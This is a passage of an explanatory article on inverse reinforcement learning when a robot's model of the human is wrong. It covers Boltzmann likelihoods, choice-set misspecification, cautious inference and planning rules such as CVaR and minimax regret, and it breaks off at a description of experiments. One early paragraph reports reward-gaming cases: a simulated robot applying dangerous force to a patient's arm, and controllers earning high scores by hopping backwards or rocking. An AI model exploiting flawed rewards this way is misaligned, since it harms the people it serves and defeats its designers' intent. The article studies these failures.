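# Risk-averse reward learning when the robot's model of the human is wrong

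## How a robot infers what a person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores behaviour by how much the person values it, and a program searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well. In the inverse problem, a robot watches someone drive, shop or steer its arm, and looks for a reward function that would explain what it saw. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, set out the problem in 2000 and gave three algorithms for solving it.

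To infer a person's goals from their behaviour, a robot needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given reward function would behave. Every human model in use is wrong somewhere, but a designer can choose, to some extent, which way it errs. The model can overstate or understate the person's skill or the steadiness of their judgement, and it can be wrong about whether they intend to teach the robot. Some of these errors do more damage than others, and risk-averse reward learning is the attempt to choose the less damaging ones.

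### Why designers don't simply write the reward down

Designers can sometimes write down a robot's goal as a score. In chess, a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and a program that maximises this score learns to play very well. Most tasks have no such score. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the field and its older counterpart in economics, repeats Paul Christiano and colleagues' example that it is unclear what formula would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. A designer who tries anyway lists the features that come to mind, and the program may then find a way to score well that the designer never thought of.

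This still happens with current methods. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from a group at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a simulated robot on it, and revises it based on the result. One task is to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. A robot trained this way earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. A second benchmark includes walking and crawling, and the group wrote two simple controllers by hand to test the rewards for those two tasks. The controllers got comparable scores by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place. Better training would not have fixed this second problem, because the fault was in the rewards.

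Inferring a goal from behavior avoids having to write it as a formula. Few drivers could write down how they trade distance against traffic, hills and scenery, but their routes reveal something about it. Rawat and Rust describe work on Google Maps by Barnes and colleagues (2024), who fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application.

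A robot with a reward function can plan for itself and may do the task better than the person who taught it. A robot could instead copy the person's actions, but it would then do the task at best as well as the person, and it would have little guidance in situations the person never faced.

For a robot to infer what a person wants, the designer has to model the person instead of describing the task. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) warn in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that if that model is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have specified by hand.

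### Beliefs and the Boltzmann model

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One that gives zero to everything fits all behaviour whatsoever, since nothing the person does could then be a mistake. Ng and Russell dealt with this by rules of thumb that picked out a single reward function, favouring the one that set the observed behaviour furthest apart from the alternatives. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir kept all the candidates and gave each a probability. The resulting distribution over reward functions is the robot's belief, and the robot updates it by Bayes' rule:

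P(r | c) = P(c | r) × P(r) / (the sum of P(c | r′) × P(r′) over all candidates r′)

Here r is a candidate reward function and c is what the person did. P(r) is the prior, the probability the robot gave r before seeing c. P(c | r) is the likelihood, the probability that a person who wanted r would have done c. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. After several demonstrations, the robot multiplies their likelihoods, which assumes that the demonstrations are independent given the reward function.

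All of the psychology sits in the likelihood. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, which *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats as standard:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(c)) / (the sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over all options c′ in C)

C is the choice set, the options from which the person picked. The rationality coefficient β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the person always takes the best option. In between, if one option's reward is higher than another's by d, the person is exp(βd) times as likely to choose it, so only differences in reward matter.

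Because β and the reward enter the model only as a product, the robot cannot separate them using behaviour alone. Someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can behave the same way as someone who cares little but chooses carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to show that a wrong β is equivalent to a rescaled reward, as long as the rescaled reward is still a candidate. If the designer has fixed the scale of the candidate rewards in advance, β instead controls how much a single observation changes the robot's belief.

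Economists have used the Boltzmann model's exponential formula since the 1970s, under the name of the logit model. Rawat and Rust point out that economics and reward learning interpret it differently. Economists assume that people always choose what is best for them, and that their choices look random because they weigh things the observer can't see. Ramachandran and Amir treated the randomness as real error. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming as little as possible (maximum entropy) about a person who settles for an option that is, on average, within a fixed distance of the best. These are decent reasons to start with the Boltzmann model, but they aren't evidence that people behave this way.

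### The coffee cup

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A person uses a joystick to steer an assistive robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The arm has many joints and the joystick is awkward, so this person can't keep the cup level. The best they can do is avoid turning it upside down.

Suppose the arm could follow trajectories that spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee, but the person can produce only the last two. The robot considers two reward functions: "keep upright", which equals minus the fraction spilled, and "spill", which equals plus the fraction spilled. The robot initially gives each a probability of one half, and β is 5. The person spills 75%.

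A robot that knows the person's true options compares only a 75% spill with a 100% spill. If the person wants the cup upright, these have rewards of −0.75 and −1. The Boltzmann weights are exp(−3.75) = 0.0235 and exp(−5) = 0.0067, so the probability of the smaller spill is 0.0235 / 0.0302, or about 78%. If the person wants to spill, the rewards are 0.75 and 1 and the probabilities swap.

| The person spills | Probability under "keep upright" | Probability under "spill" |
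|---|---|---|
| 75% | 78% | 22% |
| 100% | 22% | 78% |

The priors are equal, so they cancel in Bayes' rule, and the robot's belief in "keep upright" after this one demonstration is 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.22), or 78%. Although the demonstration left the cup mostly empty, it is evidence that the person wanted the cup full, because their only other option was worse. Under this belief, spilling more coffee lowers the expected reward, so the robot's best plan is the trajectory that spills nothing, even though the person could not demonstrate it.

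### What the robot assumes about the person

The figure of 78% rests on three assumptions that the robot cannot read off from the spill itself.

To infer what a person wants from what they chose, the robot has to know which options they had, called the choice set. When a person compares two trajectories on a screen, the robot knows both options. In a demonstration, it sees only what the person did and has to guess what else they could have done. Jeon and colleagues flag this as a risk. In the coffee example, a robot that thought all five trajectories were open to the person would conclude that they like spilling. The robot can misjudge the choice set because the person has limited skill, but also because they didn't notice an option. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging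 because it is the only bag they noticed, although the shop also has a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

The robot also has to know how reliably the person chooses. The standard model represents this with a single number, β, and assumes that errors fall at random around the best option, but real errors are often systematic. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes a model that allows for systematic error, and argues that if the standard model can't explain what people do when the reward is known, it will not recover the right reward when the reward is unknown. Some choices only look like errors because the data are incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look at settings such as healthcare,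 where the records may omit things the clinician knew at the time, so that a near-optimal decision looks like a bad one.

The last assumption is about whether the person is trying to teach the robot. The calculation above treats the person as literal, meaning that they just carry the coffee as well as they can. A pedagogic person acts so as to show the robot the goal, and may do something that would be pointless if nobody were watching. Jeon and colleagues similarly distinguish between information that people communicate on purpose and information that they leak. A robot can learn something about a household from shoes lined up by the front door, though whoever lined them up probably wasn't thinking of a robot. Someone guiding a robot's arm through a training session very likely is thinking of the robot. The same movement can support different conclusions in the two cases, so the robot needs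 some view about which kind of person it is watching.

The robot also makes assumptions about other things, such as how the person thinks the world works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on people's imperfections assumes that a person's way of acting stays fixed over time. This assumption fails for someone new to a joystick, whose way of using it changes within an hour.

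### What more data can and cannot cure

A human model is misspecified when it differs from how the person really behaves. Misspecification is easy to confuse with random noise and uncertainty, which are more benign. The coffee example contains both noise and uncertainty, even though its human model is exactly right.

Because human choices are noisy, a person who wants the cup upright will still turn it completely over 22% of the time when β is 5. A robot that saw only that demonstration would give "keep upright" a probability of 22%. More demonstrations correct for these slips. In ten, we would expect about eight of the smaller spill and two of the larger. Each of the two cancels one of the eight, and the remaining six leave odds of about 1,800 to 1 in favour of "keep upright".

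After seeing a single 75% spill, the robot still gives "spill" a 22% probability, which is the right amount of doubt given the evidence. The doubt shrinks with more evidence: a second identical demonstration raises "keep upright" to 92%, and a third raises it to 98%. However, more of the same data cannot distinguish two reward functions that predict the same behaviour in every situation the robot observes. The robot then needs to see the person in different surroundings, and Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Until then, a correct belief stays spread over both candidates.

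With a misspecified model, extra data can make the robot's inferences worse. In a version of the peanut example with invented numbers, the robot uses a β of 1 and considers two reward functions. The first assigns 1 to the flashy bag and 0 to the plain one, and the second, which is the true one, assigns the reverse. The robot wrongly assumes that the shopper sees both bags, so it calculates that the probability of each flashy purchase is 73% under the first function and 27% under the second. But the shopper never notices the plain bag and buys the flashy one every week. After five weeks, a robot that began undecided is 99.3% sure of the wrong reward function, and nothing in its calculation makes it more cautious.

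Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved the general result behind this. When the observations are independent draws from one fixed source that no candidate matches, belief concentrates around the candidate closest to the source in Kullback–Leibler divergence, under technical conditions on the prior and the model's complexity. This divergence measures how much worse a candidate predicts the data than the source would. In the shop, the closest candidate is the taste for flashy packaging. Jewson (2026), in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, adds that collecting more data generally does not help, and that the spread of the belief is no longer a reliable guide to how far off the estimate might be.

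Under the theorem, a wrong model can still lead to the right answer, because the closest candidate may contain it. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, a statistician who assumes bell-shaped errors when fitting a curve can recover the correct curve even if the errors have another shape. Whether the same is true of reward inference depends on how the human model is wrong. Robots that use the most common human models seem to need the error to be harmless, because Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge all of those models, including the Boltzmann model, to be misspecified.

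Checking whether the fitted model predicts what the person does next is worthwhile, but it doesn't test whether the model has correctly inferred what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans argue that machine learning is good at predicting observable signals but much less able to show whether it has correctly inferred hidden quantities such as preferences. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. Put into the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, this reward reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly, whatever the person wants. For the coffee drinker, it would correctly rank the 75% spill above the 100% spill, but it would contain no usable score for a clean carry, which the person never performed.

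## What "risk-averse" and "worst case" mean for a learner

Writers on reward inference use "risk-averse" in two senses. In cautious inference, the robot draws weaker conclusions from a person's behaviour than a learner with the correct human model would. In cautious planning, the robot chooses actions that do acceptably under many of the reward functions it has not ruled out. A robot can have either one without the other, so a theorem about one implies little about the other.

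### Caution in the belief

Jonnavittula and Losey define risk by how confident the robot becomes. They measure confidence by the Shannon entropy of its belief:

H = −(the sum of b(r) × log₂ b(r) over all candidates r)

Here b(r) is the probability that the robot assigns to reward function r. With two candidates, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when the robot is certain, to 1 bit, when it considers both equally likely. High entropy can be justified when the evidence is weak, so Jonnavittula and Losey compare the robot with an ideal learner that sees the same demonstrations and knows the person's true choice set. They call a robot risk-averse if its belief has more entropy than the ideal learner's, and risk-seeking if it has less.

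In the coffee example, the learner that knew the person's true options ended up 78% sure of "keep upright", with an entropy of 0.77 bits. A second robot assumes the 75% spill was the person's only option. It learns nothing from the demonstration, so it stays 50% sure of each reward, with an entropy of 1 bit. A third robot assumes the person could have chosen any of the five trajectories. It becomes 92% sure of "spill", with an entropy of 0.39 bits. By this definition, the second robot is risk-averse and the third is risk-seeking. Jonnavittula and Losey state a general version of this pattern, which depends on additional premises.

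Entropy measures how spread out a belief is, not whether it is correct. A robot that is 92% sure of the right reward function has the same entropy as one that is 92% sure of the wrong one. A robot can also be underconfident and badly wrong, as Freedman and colleagues found in a simulated grid with patches of lava. Their simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long route that crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered, and rejected, a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Compared with a robot that knew which routes the person had considered, it had 0.614 more entropy in its belief and earned 0.666 less reward.

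### Caution in the action

Once the robot has a belief about the reward function, it still needs a rule for choosing an action. It doesn't have to pick one reward function to act on, even the most probable one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), which discusses the same problem in medicine and climate policy, argues that a decision maker whose evidence fits several hypotheses can choose sensibly without accepting any of them. It also points out that a doctor should care about how much harm a mistake would do, as well as how likely it is.

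Suppose a robot gives 80% to reward function A and 20% to reward function B, and has three possible actions.

| Action | Reward under A | Reward under B | Expected value | Poorest result | Largest regret | Average of worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | −20 | 4 | −20 | 22 | −20 |
| Careful | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

**Expected value** weights each reward by its probability and sums the results. The bold action's expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, which is higher than the alternative's 2.8, so the robot chooses the bold action.

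**Maximin** picks the action with the best worst-case result, which here is the careful one. It uses no probabilities. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) traces the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 and 1950 studied decision makers who assign no probabilities to the possibilities they face.

**Minimax regret** chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much less an action earns than the best action under the same reward function. If A is true, the best action earns 10, so the careful action has a regret of 7 and doing nothing has a regret of 10. If B is true, the best action earns 2, so the bold action has a regret of 22. The rule chooses the careful action because its regret is at most 7, whichever of A and B is true. Leonard Savage suggested this rule in 1951, in a review of Wald's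 book. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies it to a planner that knows only a set of feasible reward functions. The paper describes the problem as a game in which an adversary sees the plan and then picks the reward function that gives it the most regret.

Maximin and minimax regret choose the same action in this example, but they would differ if the careful action earned −1 under B instead of 2. Maximin would then choose to do nothing, because every other action could lose something. Minimax regret would still choose the careful action, because its largest regret is 7, compared with 10 for doing nothing. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret because it penalises a plan under a given reward function only if another plan would have done better under that same function, whereas maximin can give up large gains to avoid a small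 loss.

**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** is the average result within a chosen worst fraction of cases. At 20%, the worst cases for the bold action are those in which B is true, so its CVaR is −20 and the careful action has the higher CVaR. At 50%, the worst cases include all of B's 20% probability and 30 percentage points of A's 80%. The bold action then averages (0.2 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −2, against 2.6 for the careful one. The bold action has the higher CVaR only when the fraction exceeds about 83%. At 100%, CVaR equals the expected value.

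A belief over a few candidates often has to split one of them in this way. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a formula that does the splitting automatically. With X as the reward and q as the worst fraction, it reads:

CVaR = the maximum over σ of [σ − (expected value of max(σ − X, 0)) / q]

For the bold action at q = 0.5, the maximum is at σ = 10 and equals 10 − (0.2 × 30) / 0.5 = −2, as before. The meaning of α varies between papers. Brown and colleagues write α = 0.99 for the worst 1%, while *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) uses α for the worst fraction itself.

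Chow and colleagues also use a second way of writing CVaR, which shows why CVaR might help a robot whose model of the human is wrong. CVaR at fraction q equals the lowest expected value that an adversary can produce by reweighting the probabilities, multiplying each by at most 1/q. At q = 0.5, the adversary can double the probability of B to 40%, which makes the expected value 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, as before. So CVaR protects a robot whose belief is off by a limited factor. It can't help if the robot gives the true reward function zero probability, because zero times any factor is still zero.

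Engineers and investors usually apply CVaR to chance events, such as a slip on a wet floor or a fall in the market. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, separate this kind of risk from uncertainty about the reward function. Their method calculates a plan's average reward under each candidate reward function, over all the ways events could turn out, and then applies CVaR to the spread of those averages. If a robot is certain of A, there is no spread, so CVaR doesn't stop it from taking a gamble with a good average reward.

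### Why a wide belief can go with a bold action

The 80/20 belief has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Suppose a learner with the correct human model would have been 95% sure of A, a belief with an entropy of 0.29 bits. The robot's inference is cautious by comparison, but a robot that maximises expected value still takes the bold action.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains why. Maximising expected reward under a belief gives the same plan as averaging the candidate reward functions and treating the average as certain. Widening the belief changes the plan only if it moves that average far enough, which in this example means raising the probability of B above 24%.

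In a less artificial case from Brown and colleagues, a factory can repair an ageing machine or leave it alone. The robot believes that the cost of leaving it is probably low, but this belief has a long tail of high costs, which grows as the machine ages. The robot samples 2,000 reward functions from this belief. If it maximises expected reward, it never repairs the machine, however old. If it maximises CVaR over the worst 1%, it always repairs the machine in the last of four stages of ageing and sometimes in the two before.

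The bold choice is reasonable if the robot's probabilities are right and it faces the same decision in many households. It averages 4 per household, compared with 2.8 for the careful choice, although one household in five gets −20. The case for cautious planning depends on some losses being unacceptable or on the probabilities being wrong, and they are likely to be wrong when the human model is misspecified.

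A robot can also plan cautiously with an overconfident belief. If it is 99% sure of A when it should be 80% sure, maximin still picks the careful action because B is still one of the candidates. CVaR at the worst 20% now picks the bold action, which scores 8.5 against 2.95 for the careful one.

### Where zero is

Ranking actions by expected value or minimax regret depends only on differences in reward between actions, but ranking them by maximin or CVaR also depends on each reward function's zero point. If we add 25 to all three rewards under B, the bold action earns 10 or 5, the careful one 3 or 27, and doing nothing 0 or 25. A Boltzmann person who wants B would behave the same, because they respond only to differences in reward. The regrets are unchanged and every expected value rises by 5, so those two rankings stay the same. But the worst results are now 5, 3 and 0, so maximin and CVaR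 at the worst 20% both pick the bold action.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem when they planned for the worst of several candidate reward functions, and concluded that rewards need a reference point. They suggest, among other options, giving the robot's starting state the same reward under every candidate, so that a very uncertain robot stays where it is. The example similarly gives "do nothing" a reward of 0 under both A and B.

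Minimax regret avoids this problem but is sensitive to scale. If the rewards under B were a tenth as large, the bold action's largest regret would fall from 22 to 2.2, and the rule would choose it. The robot can't determine the scale from behaviour alone, because it can't separate scale from β. Each of these rules therefore requires the designer to make a judgement that can't be learned from the demonstrations.

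### Worst over which set, average over which distribution

A worst-case claim is meaningful only once someone has specified which cases it covers. Suppose the designer adds a third reward function, C, under which the bold and careful actions both earn −5 and doing nothing earns 0. A maximin learner would then do nothing, even if C had a probability of one in a million. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) treats the list of possibilities as the planner's subjective choice. Whether an action is "safe in the worst case" therefore depends partly on which possibilities the designer thought to include.

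In reward learning the set can contain reward functions, as in Regan and Boutilier's work, kinds of people, or environments. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether a robot should assume that a person is literal or pedagogic. Their proof covers any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff, but only two precisely defined kinds of person. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026), the environments can differ in what actions do, in the reward and in the starting point, and a plan's score is its largest regret across all the environments.

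The set over which a worst case is taken can be too large to be useful. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, point out that a tiny error in the reward function causes a large loss in some environments. There is therefore no useful bound on performance over all possible test environments.

Average-case claims also depend on a distribution. Freedman and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a wrong choice set causes no loss on average. One condition is that the person would choose the same option from either set. The other is that the robot must be as likely to assume set X when the truth is Y as to assume Y when the truth is X. An equal gain then offsets each loss. But if robots usually assume people have more options than they do, this symmetry fails and the proof no longer applies. Freedman and colleagues measure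 regret against a robot that knows the correct choice set. That robot may itself perform poorly, so an average regret of zero means only that the wrong assumption did no extra harm on average.

### Error in the belief, the parameters and the performance

A learner can hold a wrong belief, have wrong numbers in its reward function, or perform badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a designer who tests a robot on grass and dirt and forgets that lava exists. An error of any size in the robot's reward weight for lava would not affect how it performs on grass and dirt, but the same error could destroy the robot on a map with lava.

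For this reason Hong and colleagues bound the error in the parameters, which they can define without knowing where the robot will work. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the robot's regret is at most the distance between the true and inferred weights, multiplied by the distance between the feature totals of the best trajectory and the robot's own. An error of 0.1 in the weight on lava causes a regret of at most 0.1 if the two trajectories differ by one patch of lava, and at most 10 if they differ by a hundred.

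Distance between parameters can still mislead. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that multiplying a reward function by a large number moves it far away without changing which plans it prefers. Two reward functions with values very close to zero can also be almost identical numerically but rank all plans in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all plans the same way. In their user study, Jonnavittula and Losey measured both the error in the weights and the regret.

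The main theorems on misspecified human models bound different quantities over different cases:

| Source | What the result concerns | Cases it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Jonnavittula and Losey | Entropy of the belief; probability of the true reward function | People with more or fewer options than the robot assumes |
| Freedman and colleagues | Reward lost against a robot with the correct choice set | Average over a symmetric distribution of choice sets |
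| Milli and Dragan | Payoff that the person and robot share: reward earned or accuracy of inference | One literal and one pedagogic person |
| Hong and colleagues | Squared distance between reward parameters | A person constructed to mislead the robot; average over demonstrations from one person |
| Skalse and Abate | Distance between reward functions, chosen to reflect how they rank plans | Every pair of reward functions in a stated set |

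## Assuming the person could have done less

When a robot has to guess what a person could have done, Jonnavittula and Losey recommend assuming too few options rather than too many. Most methods for inverse reinforcement learning assume too many, because they include every trajectory that the robot itself could follow. Jonnavittula and Losey designed their method for assistive robot arms, whose users may be elderly, disabled or new to a joystick. If the robot overestimates what such a person can do, it will mistake their limitations for preferences.

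### The argument

Jonnavittula and Losey's main proofs assume an idealised situation:

- The person is perfectly rational, so β is infinite and they always take the best option they have.
- The assumed choice set includes what the person actually did. The robot can always make sure of this, since it saw what they did.
- No two options have the same reward.
- The assumed set errs in only one direction. Either it contains everything the person could do plus some things they couldn't, or it contains only things they could do but leaves some out.

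Under these assumptions, inference becomes a process of elimination. The Boltzmann formula gives a probability of 1 to the best option in the assumed set and 0 to all the others, so a candidate reward function is ruled out unless it ranks the person's choice above everything else in that set. The remaining candidates keep their relative probabilities from the prior.

The robot keeps only the candidate reward functions that rank the person's choice first among the assumed options, so adding options can only eliminate more candidates. Suppose the robot assumes an option that the person never had, and that option is better, under the true reward function, than what the person did. A rational person with that reward function would have taken the better option if they had it, so the robot eliminates the true reward function. In the worst case, exactly one other candidate ranks the person's choice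 first, and the robot assigns a probability of 1 to that wrong reward function.

The robot can leave out some of the person's options without ruling out the true reward function, as long as it doesn't add any the person didn't have. The person's choice was the best of everything they could do, so it is also the best of any smaller set that includes it. The true reward function's probability can't fall below its prior either, because the robot only eliminates other candidates. In the worst case, the robot assumes the person had no alternative. Every candidate then ranks the choice first, so the robot's belief doesn't change. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), an econometrics paper, makes the same point about people in general, that we can't learn anything about someone's preferences from a choice with only one option.

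The robot can also recover more easily from learning nothing than from ruling out the true reward function. If it learns nothing from one demonstration, it can still learn from the next one, in another setting, but once it gives the true reward function a probability of zero, Bayes' rule can't raise that probability.

### The coffee cup with the wrong options

In the coffee example, the person spilled 75% of the coffee, and their only other option was to spill all of it. The table compares three assumptions the robot could make about the person's options.

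| Options the robot assumes | Probability of a 75% spill under "keep upright" | Probability of a 75% spill under "spill" | Resulting belief in "spill" | Plan with the highest expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | 1.7% | 20.5% | 92% | Spill everything |
| 75 and 100% (correct) | 78% | 22% | 22% | Spill nothing |
| 75% only | 100% | 100% | 50% | All plans tie |

When the assumed set contains all five trajectories, three would have kept more coffee in the cup than the person did, and only one would have spilled more. A 75% spill is therefore about 12 times as likely from someone who wants to spill. If the person repeats the demonstration two more times, the odds in favour of "spill" rise to about 1,800 to 1. When the assumed set contains only the observed trajectory, the robot's probability for "spill" stays at 50% however often the person repeats it.

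The first row is close to the worst case in the proof, but the person in the table is not perfectly rational. A perfectly rational person who wanted to spill and had all five options would have emptied the cup. A 75% spill would then eliminate both candidates, and the designer would at least know that something was wrong. The worst case in the proof requires a third candidate that scores a 75% spill highest. The robot would then become certain that the person wanted exactly what they did. Jonnavittula and Losey describe this as the usual failure of existing methods, in which the robot learns to spill coffee if all the demonstrations spill some.

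### Testing the premises

Jonnavittula and Losey also conclude that assuming too many options makes a robot risk-seeking and assuming too few makes it risk-averse, as measured by the entropy of its belief. They prove that assuming a larger set of options leaves the same number of candidate rewards or fewer, and they treat fewer candidates as a more concentrated belief. This is correct if all the candidates started out equally likely, because a belief spread evenly over k candidates has an entropy of log₂ k bits.

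The paper doesn't list a uniform prior among its assumptions, and without one its conclusion about entropy can fail. Suppose three candidates have prior probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, giving an entropy of about 0.16 bits. If the robot rules out the first candidate, the other two become equally likely and the entropy rises to 1 bit. A robot that ruled out the first candidate because it assumed too many options would count as risk-averse, even if that candidate was the true one. The result that the true reward function survives doesn't depend on the shape of the prior, so I would put more weight on it than on the result about entropy.

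Learning nothing is safe only if it is safe to act on the prior. In the last row of the table, every trajectory has an expected reward of zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward has no reason to avoid emptying the cup. If its prior had put 60% on "spill", it would choose to empty the cup, and no number of demonstrations would change its plan. With the same prior and the correct options, a single demonstration would make it 70% sure of "keep upright". A designer who errs towards small choice sets therefore needs a harmless prior, or a robot that stops and asks when it is unsure.

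The guarantee also covers only the robot's belief, not its behaviour. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 20% to the true reward function and 40% to each of two wrong ones, which favour moving in opposite directions. The wrong ones cancel out, so the robot stays put. If a demonstration eliminates one of them, the probability of the true reward function rises to 33%, but that of the remaining wrong one rises to 67%, and the robot may now follow it. This can also happen to a learner with the correct choice set, so the problem isn't specific to small choice sets.

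Real people also make mistakes, which can mislead a robot that assumes they had too few options. Suppose the coffee drinker could also manage a 50% spill and wants the cup upright. With a β of 5, they will still spill 75% about one time in five. If the robot knows all three options, it learns nothing from this mistake, because the middle option is equally likely under both reward functions. If it assumes that only the 50% and 75% spills were possible, it becomes 78% sure of "spill", which is wrong. The proofs show that leaving out a real option can't make the robot overconfident and wrong in this way when the person is perfectly rational.

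More demonstrations would normally outweigh an occasional mistake, but this depends on how the robot came to leave options out. Economists face the same issue when they fit a logit model to a sample of the available options because the full list is too long. *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation"* (2022) disputes the claim that any subset of the true options will give the right answer in the long run. It cites Daniel McFadden's 1978 result that the estimate generally needs a correction, which depends on how the economist drew the sample.

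### Why the robot can't just wait and see

A robot could build its choice set from what it has seen the person do. The set would then contain only things the person can do, and with enough demonstrations it might become complete. Jonnavittula and Losey show that completing the set could take a very long time, because people trying to do a task well rarely demonstrate their worst options.

Scale the rewards so that the person's best option is worth 1 and their worst is worth 0. If they have n options, they pick the worst one with a probability of at most 1 / (n − 1 + exp(β)). The probability is this high only when every option except the best is worth 0. The chance of seeing the worst option at least once in N demonstrations is therefore at most:

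1 − [1 − 1 / (n − 1 + exp(β))]^N

Jonnavittula and Losey apply this to a person who can either tilt the cup or flip it over, with a β of 5. This person flips the cup about once in 149 demonstrations, so the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations. With 100 options instead of two, the bound falls to 18%.

These figures depend on how much the person minds the worse option. The calculation assumes that tilting and flipping differ by a full unit of reward, but in the table above, the two real options differ by only a quarter of a unit. With that smaller difference, the same β produces a full spill in 22% of demonstrations, and ten demonstrations would include at least one about 92% of the time. Waiting works worst with people who choose reliably, whose demonstrations are otherwise the most informative.

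A choice set built from past choices is also a skewed sample, because the options people like turn up more often. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) treats past choices as such a sample, and warns that the usual assurance about true subsets can mislead if it is stated without qualification. Suppose many people each choose twice between the same two options. Anyone who picks the same option both times appears to have had no alternative, so the robot learns nothing from them, and anyone who picks each option once appears indifferent. The robot could watch thousands of people without discovering that nearly all of them prefer the same option.

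Watching someone work with a partner may reveal more about what they can do. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) studies pairs of robots that carry an object together, one of which has a physical limitation. The limitation affects how both robots move, so a helper that later replaces the unimpaired robot can infer the limitation from both robots' movements. The method still needs a model of how the two robots choose their actions.

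### Inventing the alternatives

Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm starts with the demonstrations and adds trajectories that are similar to them or simpler to perform, on the assumption that someone who managed the demonstrations could probably have managed these too. It generates the added trajectories in three ways.

Noisier alternatives are the demonstrated trajectory bent by a random amount, as if the person's hand had slipped on the joystick. Sparser alternatives are trajectories close to the demonstration that need less input. To find one, the robot looks for the sequence of joystick commands U that minimises:

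‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ × ‖U‖₁²

Here ξ is the demonstrated trajectory, g(U) is the trajectory that the commands would produce, and ‖U‖₁ is the total size of the commands. A larger λ favours less input over a closer match. Steadier alternatives come from the same search with a different penalty, the sum of squared changes from each command to the next:

‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ × Σ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖²

The robot adds all of these trajectories to the assumed choice set and then updates its belief with the ordinary Boltzmann formula.

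Carrying a cup with a joystick takes constant small corrections, so a person who made fewer of them, or changed their commands less often, would usually spill more. Compared with these alternatives, a 75% spill looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright. Noisy alternatives help less, because a random error can reduce the spill as easily as increase it. If the noisy versions of the 75% spill are a 70% spill and an 80% spill, the robot stays 50% sure of each reward function. If it adds a sparse alternative that spills everything, its belief in "keep upright" rises to 66%.

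The 70% spill in this example breaks a premise of the proofs. The person might produce it by luck but can't choose it, so the assumed set no longer contains only real options. If the person were perfectly rational, that trajectory alone would eliminate "keep upright". The algorithm is designed to underestimate what people can do, but it may not succeed, so the guarantee for true subsets doesn't automatically apply to it.

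### The experiments

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the algorithm on simulated people in four environments, each of which limited what the person could see or do. In one, the person steers a point towards a goal while avoiding lava, but sees only a small area around it. In two others, the person balances a pole on a cart or lands a spacecraft, and can change their input only so often, to mimic human reaction times. In the last, the person guides three race cars through an obstacle course but can steer only one at a time.

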